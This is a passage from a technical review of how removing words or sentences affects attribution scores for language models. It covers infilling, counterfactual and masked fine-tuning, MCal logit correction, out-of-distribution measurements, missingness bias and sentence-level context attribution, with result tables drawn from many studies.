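But natural replacements may not be the reason. Zhao and Shan also ran the method with random words from the vocabulary instead of RoBERTa's predictions. Random words gave better results for all six models on the test that removes important tokens, and for four of the six on the test that keeps them. RoBERTa's predictions clearly improved speed. The loop stopped after 108 to 364 steps on average, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random words. Random words may have done better partly because the longer runs gave more measurements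 to average.

Results from 2026 are mixed. On Pramanik and colleagues' test, which uses a science passage and an irrelevant story, ReAGent was the best of the nine existing methods on all four models, scoring from 3.35 to 3.78. HETA scored higher, from 4.25 to 5.10, but it needs access to the model's internals. By the paper's definition, a method that never assigns negative scores cannot exceed 1 on this test, so the scale of the numbers is unclear and only the ranking is usable.

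Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found much weaker results for ReAGent. They adjusted Zhao and Shan's tests so that every method removes the same expected share of the text, and used two models from the Llama and Mistral families with seven to eight billion parameters. When they kept the important tokens, ReAGent scored 0.459 and 0.419 on the two models, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. When they removed the important tokens, ReAGent did no better than chance, scoring 0.761 and 0.502 compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores.

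To save computation, Huang and Chan stopped ReAGent's loop after at most 32 steps, whereas Zhao and Shan needed 108 to 364 on average. The test therefore shows how ReAGent performs with limited computation, which is how many people would have to use it on a large model, but it isn't a fair test of the method at full strength.

### Using the model's own expectations

BERT and RoBERTa may expect different words from the model that is being explained. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this by taking the likelihoods from that model itself. For a word in the middle of a prompt, they calculate the likelihood with Bayes' rule:

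likelihood of w in the gap ∝ P(w given the text before) × P(text after, given the text before and w)

A word has to follow naturally from the beginning of the prompt and make the rest likely. The symbol ∝ means the products still need rescaling to add up to one. The method then averages the probability of the model's response over all the candidates, as input marginalization does for a classifier's output.

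The scores of predictable words have an even stricter limit here. A word's score is the logarithm of the response's probability with the full prompt divided by its average probability over the candidates. That average is at least q times the probability with the full prompt, so the score cannot exceed log(1/q). For a word as predictable as "stepping", the maximum is 0.021 in natural logarithms, however high a probability the model gives its response.

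Shilpika and colleagues use the entropy of the likelihoods, which is low when few words fit the gap, to find out why a token's score is near zero. In their tests on eight models, most tokens with scores near zero had low entropy, so the context already implied them. They call a token "noise" if its score is near zero and its entropy is high, because the context does not determine it and it has no effect on the response. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the oldest models tested, had more of these tokens than the others. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models had learned the patterns of their training text less well.

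Negative scores can help improve a prompt. One prompt labelled its text "Passage", which the tokenizer of a small Llama model splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and "entence" was a more likely token in that position under the model. Changing the label to either "Sentence" or "Passentence" produced a more coherent answer. "Passentence" is not a word, so a replacement that is likely under the model need not be natural to a person.

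Shilpika and colleagues report that their scores were better than or close to those of five other methods, including ReAGent and ordinary occlusion, in most comparisons. The experiment used only seven prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so it is too small to establish a ranking. The method also takes a lot of computation because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. They suggest keeping only the most likely candidates, the same shortcut that made input marginalization practical, but have not yet tested it.

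## Adapting the model to missing words

Infilling makes the altered text look natural to the model, but researchers can also leave the gaps in and adjust the model or its outputs instead. Some train the model on many texts with words removed, so that it should treat a gap as missing information rather than as strange input. Others leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs.

### Training on texts with gaps

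Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training. It changes each batch of training texts as follows:

1. Copy every text in the batch.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
3. Remove the other tokens, also chosen at random.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together, giving each copy the same label as its original.

Removing the words that an explanation method selects would be more realistic, but such methods can need thousands of runs for one text, which is far too slow during training. Training on incomplete text is meant to make the model's reaction to missing words depend on the training data instead of on accidents such as the random seed. Hase and colleagues object to ordinary deletion scores mainly because the scores depend on such accidents, but they do not claim that this training removes the influence of those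 accidents completely.

Adapting the model to missing words slightly reduces its accuracy on complete texts. According to the supplement to Hase and colleagues' paper, accuracy fell on five of six datasets, by 0.7 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 1.5 points, on a dataset where the margin of error for each model was about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues measured robustness by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recording how far accuracy fell. They tested BERT on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related. Counterfactual training improved robustness by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between deletion, the mask token, attention masking and zero vectors. The only significant difference left was a gap of 2.2 points between attention masking and zero vectors when 80% of the tokens were missing.

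One adapted model may not handle every removal method. Hase and colleagues trained separate models for each method. Shinoda and colleagues found that low confidence on one kind of damage did not always carry over to another, which suggests that text with deleted words may still be out of distribution for a model trained with mask tokens.

The training also does not cover some inputs. When a task combines a question with a document, Hase and colleagues remove words only from the document, so their models are not trained on incomplete questions, such as the one that Feng and colleagues reduced to "did". The training copies also lack at least half of their tokens, whereas leave-one-out removes only one. A model that handles both complete texts and small fragments can probably handle a single missing token, and the test with 20% removed partly checks this, but the training does not target this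 case.

### Masking any share of the text

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) covers inputs with any number of missing words, from one to all of them. The method starts with RoBERTa, which was originally trained to predict masked tokens. That training typically masks only about 15% of a text, and later training on a specific task may erase what the model learned about the mask token.

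Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, it picks a rate uniformly at random between 0% and 100% and masks about that share of the tokens. They decide when to stop training by using both the original validation data and a masked copy. Otherwise, they might choose a version of the model that is good only at complete texts.

They tested the method on 16 datasets, with five random seeds each. Performance on complete texts did not fall, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two artificial reasoning tasks. Training only on masked texts, without the intact half of the batch, lowered performance on complete texts and often failed.

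When every token is masked, the input contains little information beyond the text's length, so a model should predict the most common class. Models trained with masked fine-tuning did at least as well as this baseline, but those trained with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. The latter must have predicted less common classes without evidence, and such arbitrary predictions distort Shapley values and LIME scores.

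Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether masked texts were out-of-distribution. The test records the values inside the network for a set of validation texts, then calculates how unusual a new text's values are compared with those. It combines the results into one p-value, and anything below 0.05 counts as out-of-distribution. They masked the words that various attribution methods ranked highest, since a text without its most important words may look different from one with random gaps. The masked texts passed the test consistently only when the model had undergone masked fine-tuning.

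The test's design makes the adapted models more likely to pass, because their validation texts also contain random gaps. The test therefore mainly shows that texts with important words removed are not much more unusual for these models than texts with random words removed. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a test of this kind can detect a difference but cannot prove that there is none.

They argue that leave-one-out is more faithful when the model has been trained on inputs with missing words, and on their adapted models it generally did better than gradient methods. But they did not measure its faithfulness on models with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider that measurement invalid. So the experiment does not show how much the adaptation improved leave-one-out.

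A developer has to adopt the method before releasing the model. The method also does not transfer directly to chatbot-style models, which never learned to use a mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest teaching such models a mask token in extra training, or stating in the prompt that some of the text is redacted.

### Training a copy

Another option is to train only a copy and keep using the original model. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) do this in *F-Fidelity* to test explanations. They train the copy on inputs with up to 10% of the elements missing, then remove some of the highest-scoring elements and measure how far the copy's accuracy falls. The test never removes more than 10% of the input, so it stays within the range the copy was trained on.

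Suppose an explanation selects 40 words in a 100-word review. By default, the test would remove half of them, but the limit reduces this from 20 words to 10. The test removes 10 of the 40 at random, repeats this 50 times and averages the results.

The table shows the accuracy of the original models and the trained copies when random elements are missing. The text models classify film reviews, and a removed token becomes a zero. The image model is included for comparison.

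| Model | Version | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, LSTM | Original | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Text, LSTM | Copy | 82.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Text, transformer | Original | 80.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Text, transformer | Copy | 80.7% | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| Images, ResNet | Original | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| Images, ResNet | Copy | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are naturally robust to missing words, and that simpler tests are good enough for text. To evaluate the tests, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and checked whether each test ranked the less noisy versions higher. On text, the ordinary test with the original model already ranked the versions almost perfectly.

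The table supports this conclusion for the LSTM, which gained nothing from the extra training, but not for the transformer. With 10% of the tokens missing, the original transformer lost 7.6 points and the copy lost only 1.8. If the copy's loss reflects the missing information, about three quarters of the original's loss came from unfamiliar input. The networks were also small, with at most four transformer layers, so the result is weak evidence about BERT or larger models.

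### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues do not train the model at all. Their method, MCal, adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores for each class before their conversion into probabilities. If f(x′) is the list of logits for a text x′ with missing words, the corrected logits are

v = W f(x′) + b

W is a table of numbers with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class, so a multiple-choice question with four options needs 16 + 4 = 20 numbers. In the simplest case, removing words lowers the logit for "positive" by the same amount in every text, and b adds that amount back.

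To find W and b, MCal takes pairs of complete and altered texts. The target is the class c that the frozen model predicts for the complete text, whether or not that prediction is right. MCal minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = log(Σₖ exp(vₖ)) − v_c

which is the negative logarithm of the corrected probability of class c.

This loss is convex in W and b, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The frozen model's logits are fixed, so each corrected logit vₖ is a linear function of W and b. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex when its inputs are linear functions of W and b. Subtracting the linear term v_c and averaging over texts both preserve convexity. Fitting took five seconds or less in the reported experiments on training speed.

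The right correction depends on how much of the text is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate W and b for each removal rate, in steps of 10% for text. For a given input, they apply the pair fitted at the closest rate.

The text experiments with MCal used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The table gives the missingness bias, which measures how much the overall shares of the predicted answers shift when words are missing. Lower values are better.

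| Approach | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with UNKWORDS, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Retraining on texts with gaps | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA, while retraining barely helped. However, the comparison favours MCal because it used a separate correction for each removal rate. The retrained model was used at every rate after training on texts with about half their words missing. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction for all rates usually does worse than retraining.

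The measure also compares only the overall share of predictions that each class receives. In these tests, the classes are the letters of the answer options, so the bias is a tendency to favour certain letters when words are missing from a question. Removing that tendency is useful, but a model that picked letters at random in the original proportions would also have a bias of zero. It is reassuring that MCal did not lower accuracy, but this does not show that it improved the attribution scores.

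The evidence on explanations of text comes from a case study with GPT-4o-mini. In one MedQA question, MCal raised the LIME score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs among the options. It also reduced the dominance of "suprapubic", which only describes a location in the body. This makes the explanation more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues say it still needs checking by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness.

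### What a linear correction cannot repair

Sridhar and colleagues call missingness bias superficial because a correction as simple as MCal removes so much of it. But MCal can use only the information still present in the logits. Harbecke and Alt describe a hypothetical classifier that gives every ungrammatical text a 0.90 probability of being negative. Its logits are the same for all these texts, so MCal must give them all the same corrected output, which is 0.50 if half of the reviews are positive.

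Before the correction, every word in "It's a masterpiece." scored 0.85 and every word in "It's a failure." scored 0.05. Afterwards, every word in both reviews scores 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The correction removes the unfair difference between positive and negative reviews, but "a" still scores as high as "masterpiece". With counterfactual training, the model could learn that "It's masterpiece." is still a positive review, and the score of "a" would then fall to nearly zero.

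MCal also does little to improve leave-one-out. For a two-class classifier that outputs only the log-odds of "positive", MCal multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Every altered text lacks exactly one word, so all of them get the same correction, and the ranking of the words stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive. In a 120-word text, one missing word is less than 1% of the total, so the closest removal rate is 0%. MCal fits the correction for that rate on complete texts, so it cannot account for missing words.

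LIME and Shapley values benefit more, because they compare texts with different numbers of missing words. In the earlier invented review, the Shapley value of each praise word was lower because the classifier tended to score short fragments as positive. Correcting for this tendency could restore the higher value.

Free-text responses are harder because, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, W would contain 900 million numbers. Sridhar and colleagues warn that fitting so many numbers risks learning the quirks of the sample. They suggest adjusting each class separately, which would need only 60,000 numbers here but could not correct interactions between tokens.

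### Which model does the score describe?

One objection to all of these methods is that the explanation may describe a different model from the one in use. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to EVAL-X, which trains a special model just to evaluate explanations. Their own method avoids the problem only if the developer deploys the counterfactually trained model. Madsen and colleagues require the tested model and the deployed model to be the same. Retraining a copy of a finished model in order to explain the original raises the same objection.

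Two models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues' standard model had an accuracy of 85.8% and their adapted model 85.1%. If the two made errors on entirely different examples, they would disagree on 29% of the test set. The real figure is probably much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the accuracies alone. Even when both models give the same answer, they may rely on different words. Zheng and colleagues found that training a copy of an image classifier with more of the input missing made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original.

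MCal changes less because the network stays frozen. A user can also leave its outputs on complete texts uncorrected, so the prediction being explained is exactly the one the model made. The correction then affects only the other term in the subtraction, the output on the text with missing words, and cannot change which words the network uses in the complete text.

But the correction changes what the score means. Anyone who checks an MCal score by deleting the word and running the model will get a different result unless they also apply the correction. A developer who wants to know how the model handles typing errors or missing words needs the uncorrected score, because the correction hides the failure. Someone who wants to know how much evidence a word provides may prefer the corrected score. Reporting both would take almost no extra computation, because they use the same model runs.

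The objection therefore applies most strongly to a retrained copy of a model already in use, and does not apply to an adapted model that replaces the original. For MCal, it applies only to the comparison text.

### Guessing from fragments

Another apparent flaw in counterfactual training is that it seems to teach the model to guess. It may reduce a positive review to "a film" and keep the label "positive", although nobody could tell the sentiment from those two words.

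It does, but the loss function rewards honest guesses. Suppose that 60% of the training copies reduced to "a film" came from positive reviews. If the model gives "positive" a probability of q, its average loss on these copies is

−0.6 × log(q) − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.6. The best prediction is the fraction of such fragments that come from positive reviews, and the same reasoning applies when no text is left. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the more common answer is right 62% of the time. A model that sees none of the passage and learns nothing useful from the question should give that answer a probability of about 0.62.

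Feng and colleagues train the model to be as unsure as possible about the fragments that fool it, even if they contain some evidence. Training on fragments with their original labels instead lets the model remain confident about a fragment such as "masterpiece" and become unsure about "a film". This is better for attribution because the score is supposed to reflect the loss of evidence.

Real training may fall short of this ideal. A large network can memorize training texts and recognize them from a few leftover words, which would make it too confident about fragments. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on fragments, but accuracy does not show whether a confidence of 0.90 is justified. Their robustness measure also increases directly with better guessing, so part of the improvement of up to 22.9 points may come from better guesses rather than lower sensitivity to broken text.

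The larger risk is that the model learns to rely on quirks of the dataset. Longpre and colleagues suspected that fragments contain signals that people cannot see, and counterfactual training rewards a model for finding them. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier had linked the header word "Posting" to "Atheism". When most of a post is missing, "Posting" may be the best clue left, so training on fragments could strengthen the model's reliance on it. The word's deletion score would then accurately reflect a fault that the training had made worse.

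MCal also learns to predict from incomplete text, but its target is the model's own prediction for the complete text. For the two-class newsgroup classifier, it would have only six parameters to adjust. Because the network is frozen, MCal cannot learn that "Posting" predicts "Atheism" unless the network already responds to the word.

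## How unnatural the remaining text is to the model

Infilling and retraining are worth the effort only if unnatural text changes a model's predictions substantially. The usual test removes words and measures how far accuracy falls, but accuracy also falls because the missing words carried information. The more useful experiments hold the lost information fixed or remove words that carry very little information.

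### One missing word and half the words missing

Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy their three BERT classifiers lost after three kinds of edit: deleting one token, replacing one token using BERT, and deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does.

| Task | Accuracy on full text | Points lost: one token deleted | Points lost: one token replaced | Points lost: about half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
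| Film reviews | 87.83% | 3.52 | 2.20 | 16.38 |
| Sentence pairs | 90.92% | 4.92 | 4.86 | 25.74 |
| Questions about passages | 69.10% | 1.10 | 0.24 | 17.85 |

Guessing would achieve about 50% accuracy on the two-way tasks and 33% on the three-way sentence pairs, so the tasks are easier to compare by their accuracy above chance. Deleting one token removes 6% to 9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting half the tokens removes a little under half of it for film reviews and sentence pairs, and nearly all of it for the passages, where accuracy falls to 51%.

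Pham and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out has little need for realistic replacements, and the replacement column supports them. If broken grammar caused most of the loss, filling the gap with a likely word should have prevented most of it. Doing so made almost no difference for sentence pairs and reduced the loss by 1.3 points for film reviews. That reduction may be partly due to BERT putting the original word back.

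However, accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, while attribution scores also depend on smaller changes in the model's output. When Kim and colleagues replaced a comma with a padding token, the label stayed the same, so the edit would not affect accuracy. The comma still scores 2.5 in log-odds, which means it raised the odds of "positive" almost sixfold. So the small accuracy losses in the table show that deleting a token rarely flips the label, but the attribution scores could still be distorted.

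### The same gaps made in five ways

Hase and colleagues compared five methods of removing tokens from a text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on SNLI and on film reviews, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Since every method removed the same tokens, any difference in accuracy between methods must come from how they remove them.

The mask token and attention masking did the least harm. The better of the two beat the third-best method by the following margins, which are the largest at any removal rate.

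| Model | SNLI | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

Some methods did much worse than the third-best method. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points behind the mask token. Input marginalization was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion was up to 4.72 points behind attention masking.

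Deletion and attention masking leave the model with the same visible words, and Hase and colleagues note that only the positions differ. The grammar was equally broken in both cases, so RoBERTa's loss of up to 4.72 points came from closing the gaps. Some of this may still be lost information, because the model can use a jump in the position numbers to infer where words are missing and how many. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models tested on their knowledge of grammar. Deleting function words such as "the" and "of" lowered accuracy more than masking them.

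The poor result for input marginalization is surprising, because infilling is supposed to produce the most natural text. With a perfect language model and a perfect classifier, averaging over completions would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words. But when 80% of a review is missing, BERT has to generate most of it and may add praise or criticism that the reviewer never wrote. Hase and colleagues used only ten completions per text, but samples of up to 100 did slightly worse in their tuning runs. Infilling removes the same words as the other methods but also adds new ones, so its low accuracy does not show that the completed texts were unfamiliar.

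The comparison also misses any harm shared by all five methods. If leaving out words disrupts the model's predictions equally under every method, the gaps between the methods are zero. The gains from counterfactual training suggest that this shared harm can be large, although better guessing may explain some of the gains.

### How improbable the altered text is

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured unfamiliarity without using accuracy at all. A next-token model can rate a whole text by its negative log-likelihood:

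NLL = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ given x₁) + … + log P(xₙ given all earlier tokens)]

A higher value means a less probable text. The limit for each model was the 99th percentile of this value over 200 original texts, a level that about 1% of ordinary texts exceed. The experiment then removed 10% to 50% of the tokens, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many altered texts exceeded the limit.

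They compared two versions of Gemma with about two billion parameters: one with extra training on the classification task, and an instruction-tuned one, trained to follow requests in general. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across six attribution methods.

| Removal method | Task-trained, film reviews | Instruction-tuned, film reviews | Instruction-tuned, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
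| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% | 11.5–74.9% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% | 98.0–99.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% | 85.7–98.2% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% | 50.8–79.1% |
| Rewriting by a second language model | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% | 4.5–7.8% |

The mask token was one of the worst choices for the instruction-tuned model but one of the best for BERT, because the two models were trained differently. BERT was trained to predict masked tokens, so it treats the mask token as a sign that some unknown word belongs there. A next-token model is trained on intact text, so its training doesn't connect a mask token with a missing word. After "It's a", the mask token is a very strange next word, and it becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

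The measure also counts the improbability of the placeholder itself. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average NLL of 4 per token, and a placeholder with a probability of one in a billion replaces two typical tokens. Each placeholder contributes 20.7 to the total, so the average rises to 5.7 even if the model predicts all the other words as well as before. Percentages above 90% are therefore partly due to the placeholders' own improbability. Deletion adds no such token, which may be why it did better than placeholders here.

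The range for deletion is wide because the result depends on which tokens are deleted. Among film reviews, 20% exceeded the limit when gradient size determined which tokens to delete, compared with 84% when gradient times input did.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low percentages for the task-trained model as a sign that it is resilient to damaged text, citing earlier work in which training on a task made models less sensitive to style. But the percentages could also be low because training on one task can erode a model's general knowledge of language, so that even normal sentences look improbable and the limit becomes very high. The figures for the mask token support this second explanation. By design, about 1% of intact texts exceed the limit, but at most 0.5% of masked film reviews did. The test therefore rated masked reviews as more ordinary than real ones, so it is not a good guide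 to how natural they are.

More generally, how probable a text is doesn't determine how stable its label is. A rare surname makes a film review less probable without changing its verdict, while deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and still leave an ordinary sentence. The instruction-tuned model's percentages show that such text is rare for it, but they don't measure how much its answers change as a result.

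### Removing whole classes of words

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the answers of eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-4o. The task was the same three-way judgement about two texts as in SNLI. The researchers deleted every word of a given grammatical class from both texts and calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept:

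R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on full text − chance)

The experiments used MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, and ANLI, which was built by deliberately looking for examples that would fool strong models. The table gives the range of R across the models with full results. Most rows cover six models, and the rows marked with an asterisk cover four.

| Words deleted | MNLI | ANLI |
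|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions* | 98–99% | 94–100% |
| Pronouns | 94–99% | 92–99% |
| Determiners, such as "the" and "a" | 91–93% | 91–95% |
| Adjectives | 77–82% | 64–75% |
| Verbs | 64–79% | 49–64% |
| Nouns | 47–70% | 14–29% |
| All except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs* | 68–77% | 24–42% |
| All except nouns and verbs | 30–38% | 8–25% |

The determiner row is the best evidence here on the effect of broken grammar. Deleting every "the" and "a" makes most English sentences ungrammatical, but the models lost less than a tenth of their above-chance accuracy when determiners were deleted. Some of that loss must come from changes in meaning, since "no" and "every" are also determiners. This kind of broken grammar therefore does little harm to these models' accuracy.

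Deleting all the function words did much more harm, but it also removed more information. The second-to-last row also removes numbers, and deleting numbers alone reduced R to between 65% and 71% on ANLI. The last row also removes adverbs, which in this tagging scheme normally include "not" and "never". These words are important in MNLI because its writers often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so a model can often guess the label from the second sentence alone.

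To check this explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new examples based on recent Wikipedia text, and human volunteers checked the examples. They kept 168 examples in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid such clues. With only nouns and verbs left, the tested models kept 42% to 59% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style examples and 62% to 74% on the others. With only the nouns removed, they kept more on the MNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%).

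With the function words deleted, the models did worse on the set where those words carried the clue. If unfamiliar text were the main cause, the deletion should have done similar harm to both sets. The evidence is limited because most examples had only one human label and the second sentences were longer in the set without clues, but the pattern appeared in every model tested.

Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because no model could have been trained on the new examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether the source texts of the original collections appeared in public training data similar to that of two of the models. Across 80 comparisons, the models did not handle damaged text better when its source appeared in that data.

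High accuracy on damaged text can also mean that a model can answer without the text. On a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions, five models kept 83% to 96% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passages contained only nouns and verbs. They kept 64% to 89% with no passage at all, evidently because they had already learned many of the answers.

### A drift towards one answer

Removing words also pushed the models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI examples, up from 52% on full text. For Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, the figure rose from 63% to 96%. This effect, called missingness bias, makes ordinary accuracy misleading.

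Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore corrected the scores where they could. For each type of damage, they subtracted each answer's average score over all the examples before choosing the highest-scoring answer, much as the constant b does in MCal. On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy before the correction and 49% after it. The R values in the table above include this correction.

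A drift towards one answer can be reasonable, since "neither" may be the most sensible answer to most pairs in which both sentences have lost their nouns. But it still affects attribution, because it changes every word's score regardless of what the word contributed. The effect is probably much smaller for leave-one-out than for LIME, since Sridhar and colleagues found that missingness bias is strongly related to the share of the input removed.

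Models did not learn to handle damaged text from examples in the prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave two models prompts with five solved examples, either intact or with the nouns removed. The share of performance the models kept on damaged text differed by at most six percentage points between the two kinds of prompt, in either direction. Examples in the prompt are therefore a poor substitute for counterfactual training when a model cannot be retrained.

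### Deleting words that carry little meaning

The most direct way to isolate the effect of unnatural text is to delete only words that contribute nothing to the meaning. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) came close to this by asking GPT-4o to remove only the function words and punctuation it judged safe to delete. They then tested four small open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Because the models were already weak at this test, that drop was 14% to 18% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting only the articles reduced accuracy above chance by 5% to 8%, similar to the loss from deleting determiners in the newer and mostly larger models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested.

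The losses were mostly larger on BABILong, a test that hides a few relevant facts in a long text, but those results are harder to trust. For two of the four models, GPT-4o's selective deletions caused larger losses than deleting every function word and punctuation mark on the researchers' list. Deleting fewer words should not cause larger losses, so GPT-4o may have removed some of the relevant facts, or the differences may be noise.

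*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that deleting every "the" from a prompt had almost no effect on question answering, while deleting "a" made the answers worse. Deleting a given word did more harm in long prompts than in short ones.

What is missing from a text seems to matter more than how strange it looks. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compared four kinds of damage on science, commonsense and reading questions. Two of the most harmful were deleting words and replacing them with function words. Scrambling the letters inside words did less harm, even though the result looks nothing like normal writing. A model can often work out a scrambled word, but a deleted one may be impossible to recover. Training data also contains misspellings, which probably helps models handle scrambled words.

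Besides removing information and making the text unfamiliar, deletion may lower accuracy by removing tokens in which the model stores a summary of the text so far. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the beginning of a passage from a model's internal vectors for a single later token. Reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. They suggest that language models use the first group to store such summaries. The prompt compression study speculates similarly about the word "a".

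If this is right, deleting "a" can remove some of the model's working space as well as a word. A high deletion score for "a" would look implausible to a reader but would be faithful to the model, which used the token for something other than its meaning. Neither experiment tests this directly, because deleting a token removes its meaning, its position and its working space together. Replacing "a" with another minor word, such as "the", would keep the position and probably the working space. If the output stayed the same, the high deletion score would not be due to the word's meaning.

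## Removing sentences and passages from prompts

Someone who asks a chatbot about a long document usually wants to know which sentence, rather than which word, led to the answer. Deleting a whole sentence also leaves the others grammatical, so it could avoid much of the problem of unnatural inputs.

### Scoring a fixed response

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so researchers usually keep the original response and measure how probable it remains after a deletion. The score of a prompt sentence s is

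score(s) = log P(response given the full prompt) − log P(response given the prompt without s)

To compute the second term, the model processes the shortened prompt followed by the original response and assigns a probability to each response token, without generating new text. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means the deletion made the response ten times less probable.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task context attribution and distinguish it from finding sentences that support a statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, nothing in the document supports the claim, but deleting the misread sentence should still make the claim less probable. To explain one statement within a longer response, they score only that statement's tokens, given the prompt and the part of the response before it.

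Keeping the earlier part of the response can hide a prompt sentence's influence on the later part. Suppose a prompt reads "Ann picked 3 apples. Ben gave her 2 more. She sold them all for $2 each." The model responds, "Ann had 5 apples. She earned $10." Deleting the sentence about Ben barely affects the probability of "$10", because the response still contains "Ann had 5 apples".

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass credit back through such intermediate sentences. They score each generated sentence against everything before it, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest to add up to one. If 0.7 of the credit for "She earned $10" goes to "Ann had 5 apples", and half of the credit for that sentence goes to Ben's gift, the gift receives 0.35. On Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters, this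 improved measures of attribution quality by up to 40% on average. However, the method ignores any sentence that made the response less likely.

Some commercial models do not report probabilities, so an outsider has to generate new responses and compare them. Responses to the same prompt differ by chance, so a single pair cannot show whether changing the prompt had an effect. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample many responses to both the original prompt and an altered one, and convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning. They then test whether the two groups differ from each other more than responses to the original prompt differ among themselves.

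Rauba and colleagues replace each token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space instead of deleting it, so their score measures sensitivity to small changes in wording. A model that relies heavily on a drug's name might respond in the same way to a similar drug's name, in which case the original name would get a low score. The sampling also takes a lot of computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens, with five neighbours per token and 20 responses per altered prompt, the method needs 10,000 new responses.

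Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid these queries when explaining a response. They use examples of the target model's responses to train a separate network to score how well prompt sentences and response sentences go together. A second network is trained with the first to pick out the influential prompt sentences. Because the method learns from observed pairs, it can identify a sentence as influential when it fits the response well, even if the target model never used it.

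### What a missing sentence leaves behind

Removing a sentence from a prompt can leave the remaining text referring to something that is no longer there. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt with 12 short news items. One reports that chemists at the Varnell Institute have created a ceramic coating that turns blue when hot, and the next sentence begins "The coating could warn engineers". If the first sentence is removed, "the coating" refers to nothing, and the user's question about what colour the institute's coating turns assumes a fact that the prompt no longer contains.

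The remaining sentences are still grammatical, and readers often meet excerpts with missing context, so this text is probably less strange to a model than "It 's a ." But the first sentence's score also includes the effect of damaging the second. The score is a reasonable measure of how much the response depends on the first sentence in this document, but it would be misleading to treat it as the value of that sentence alone. Liaw and colleagues remove whole news items, which keeps the references within each item intact.

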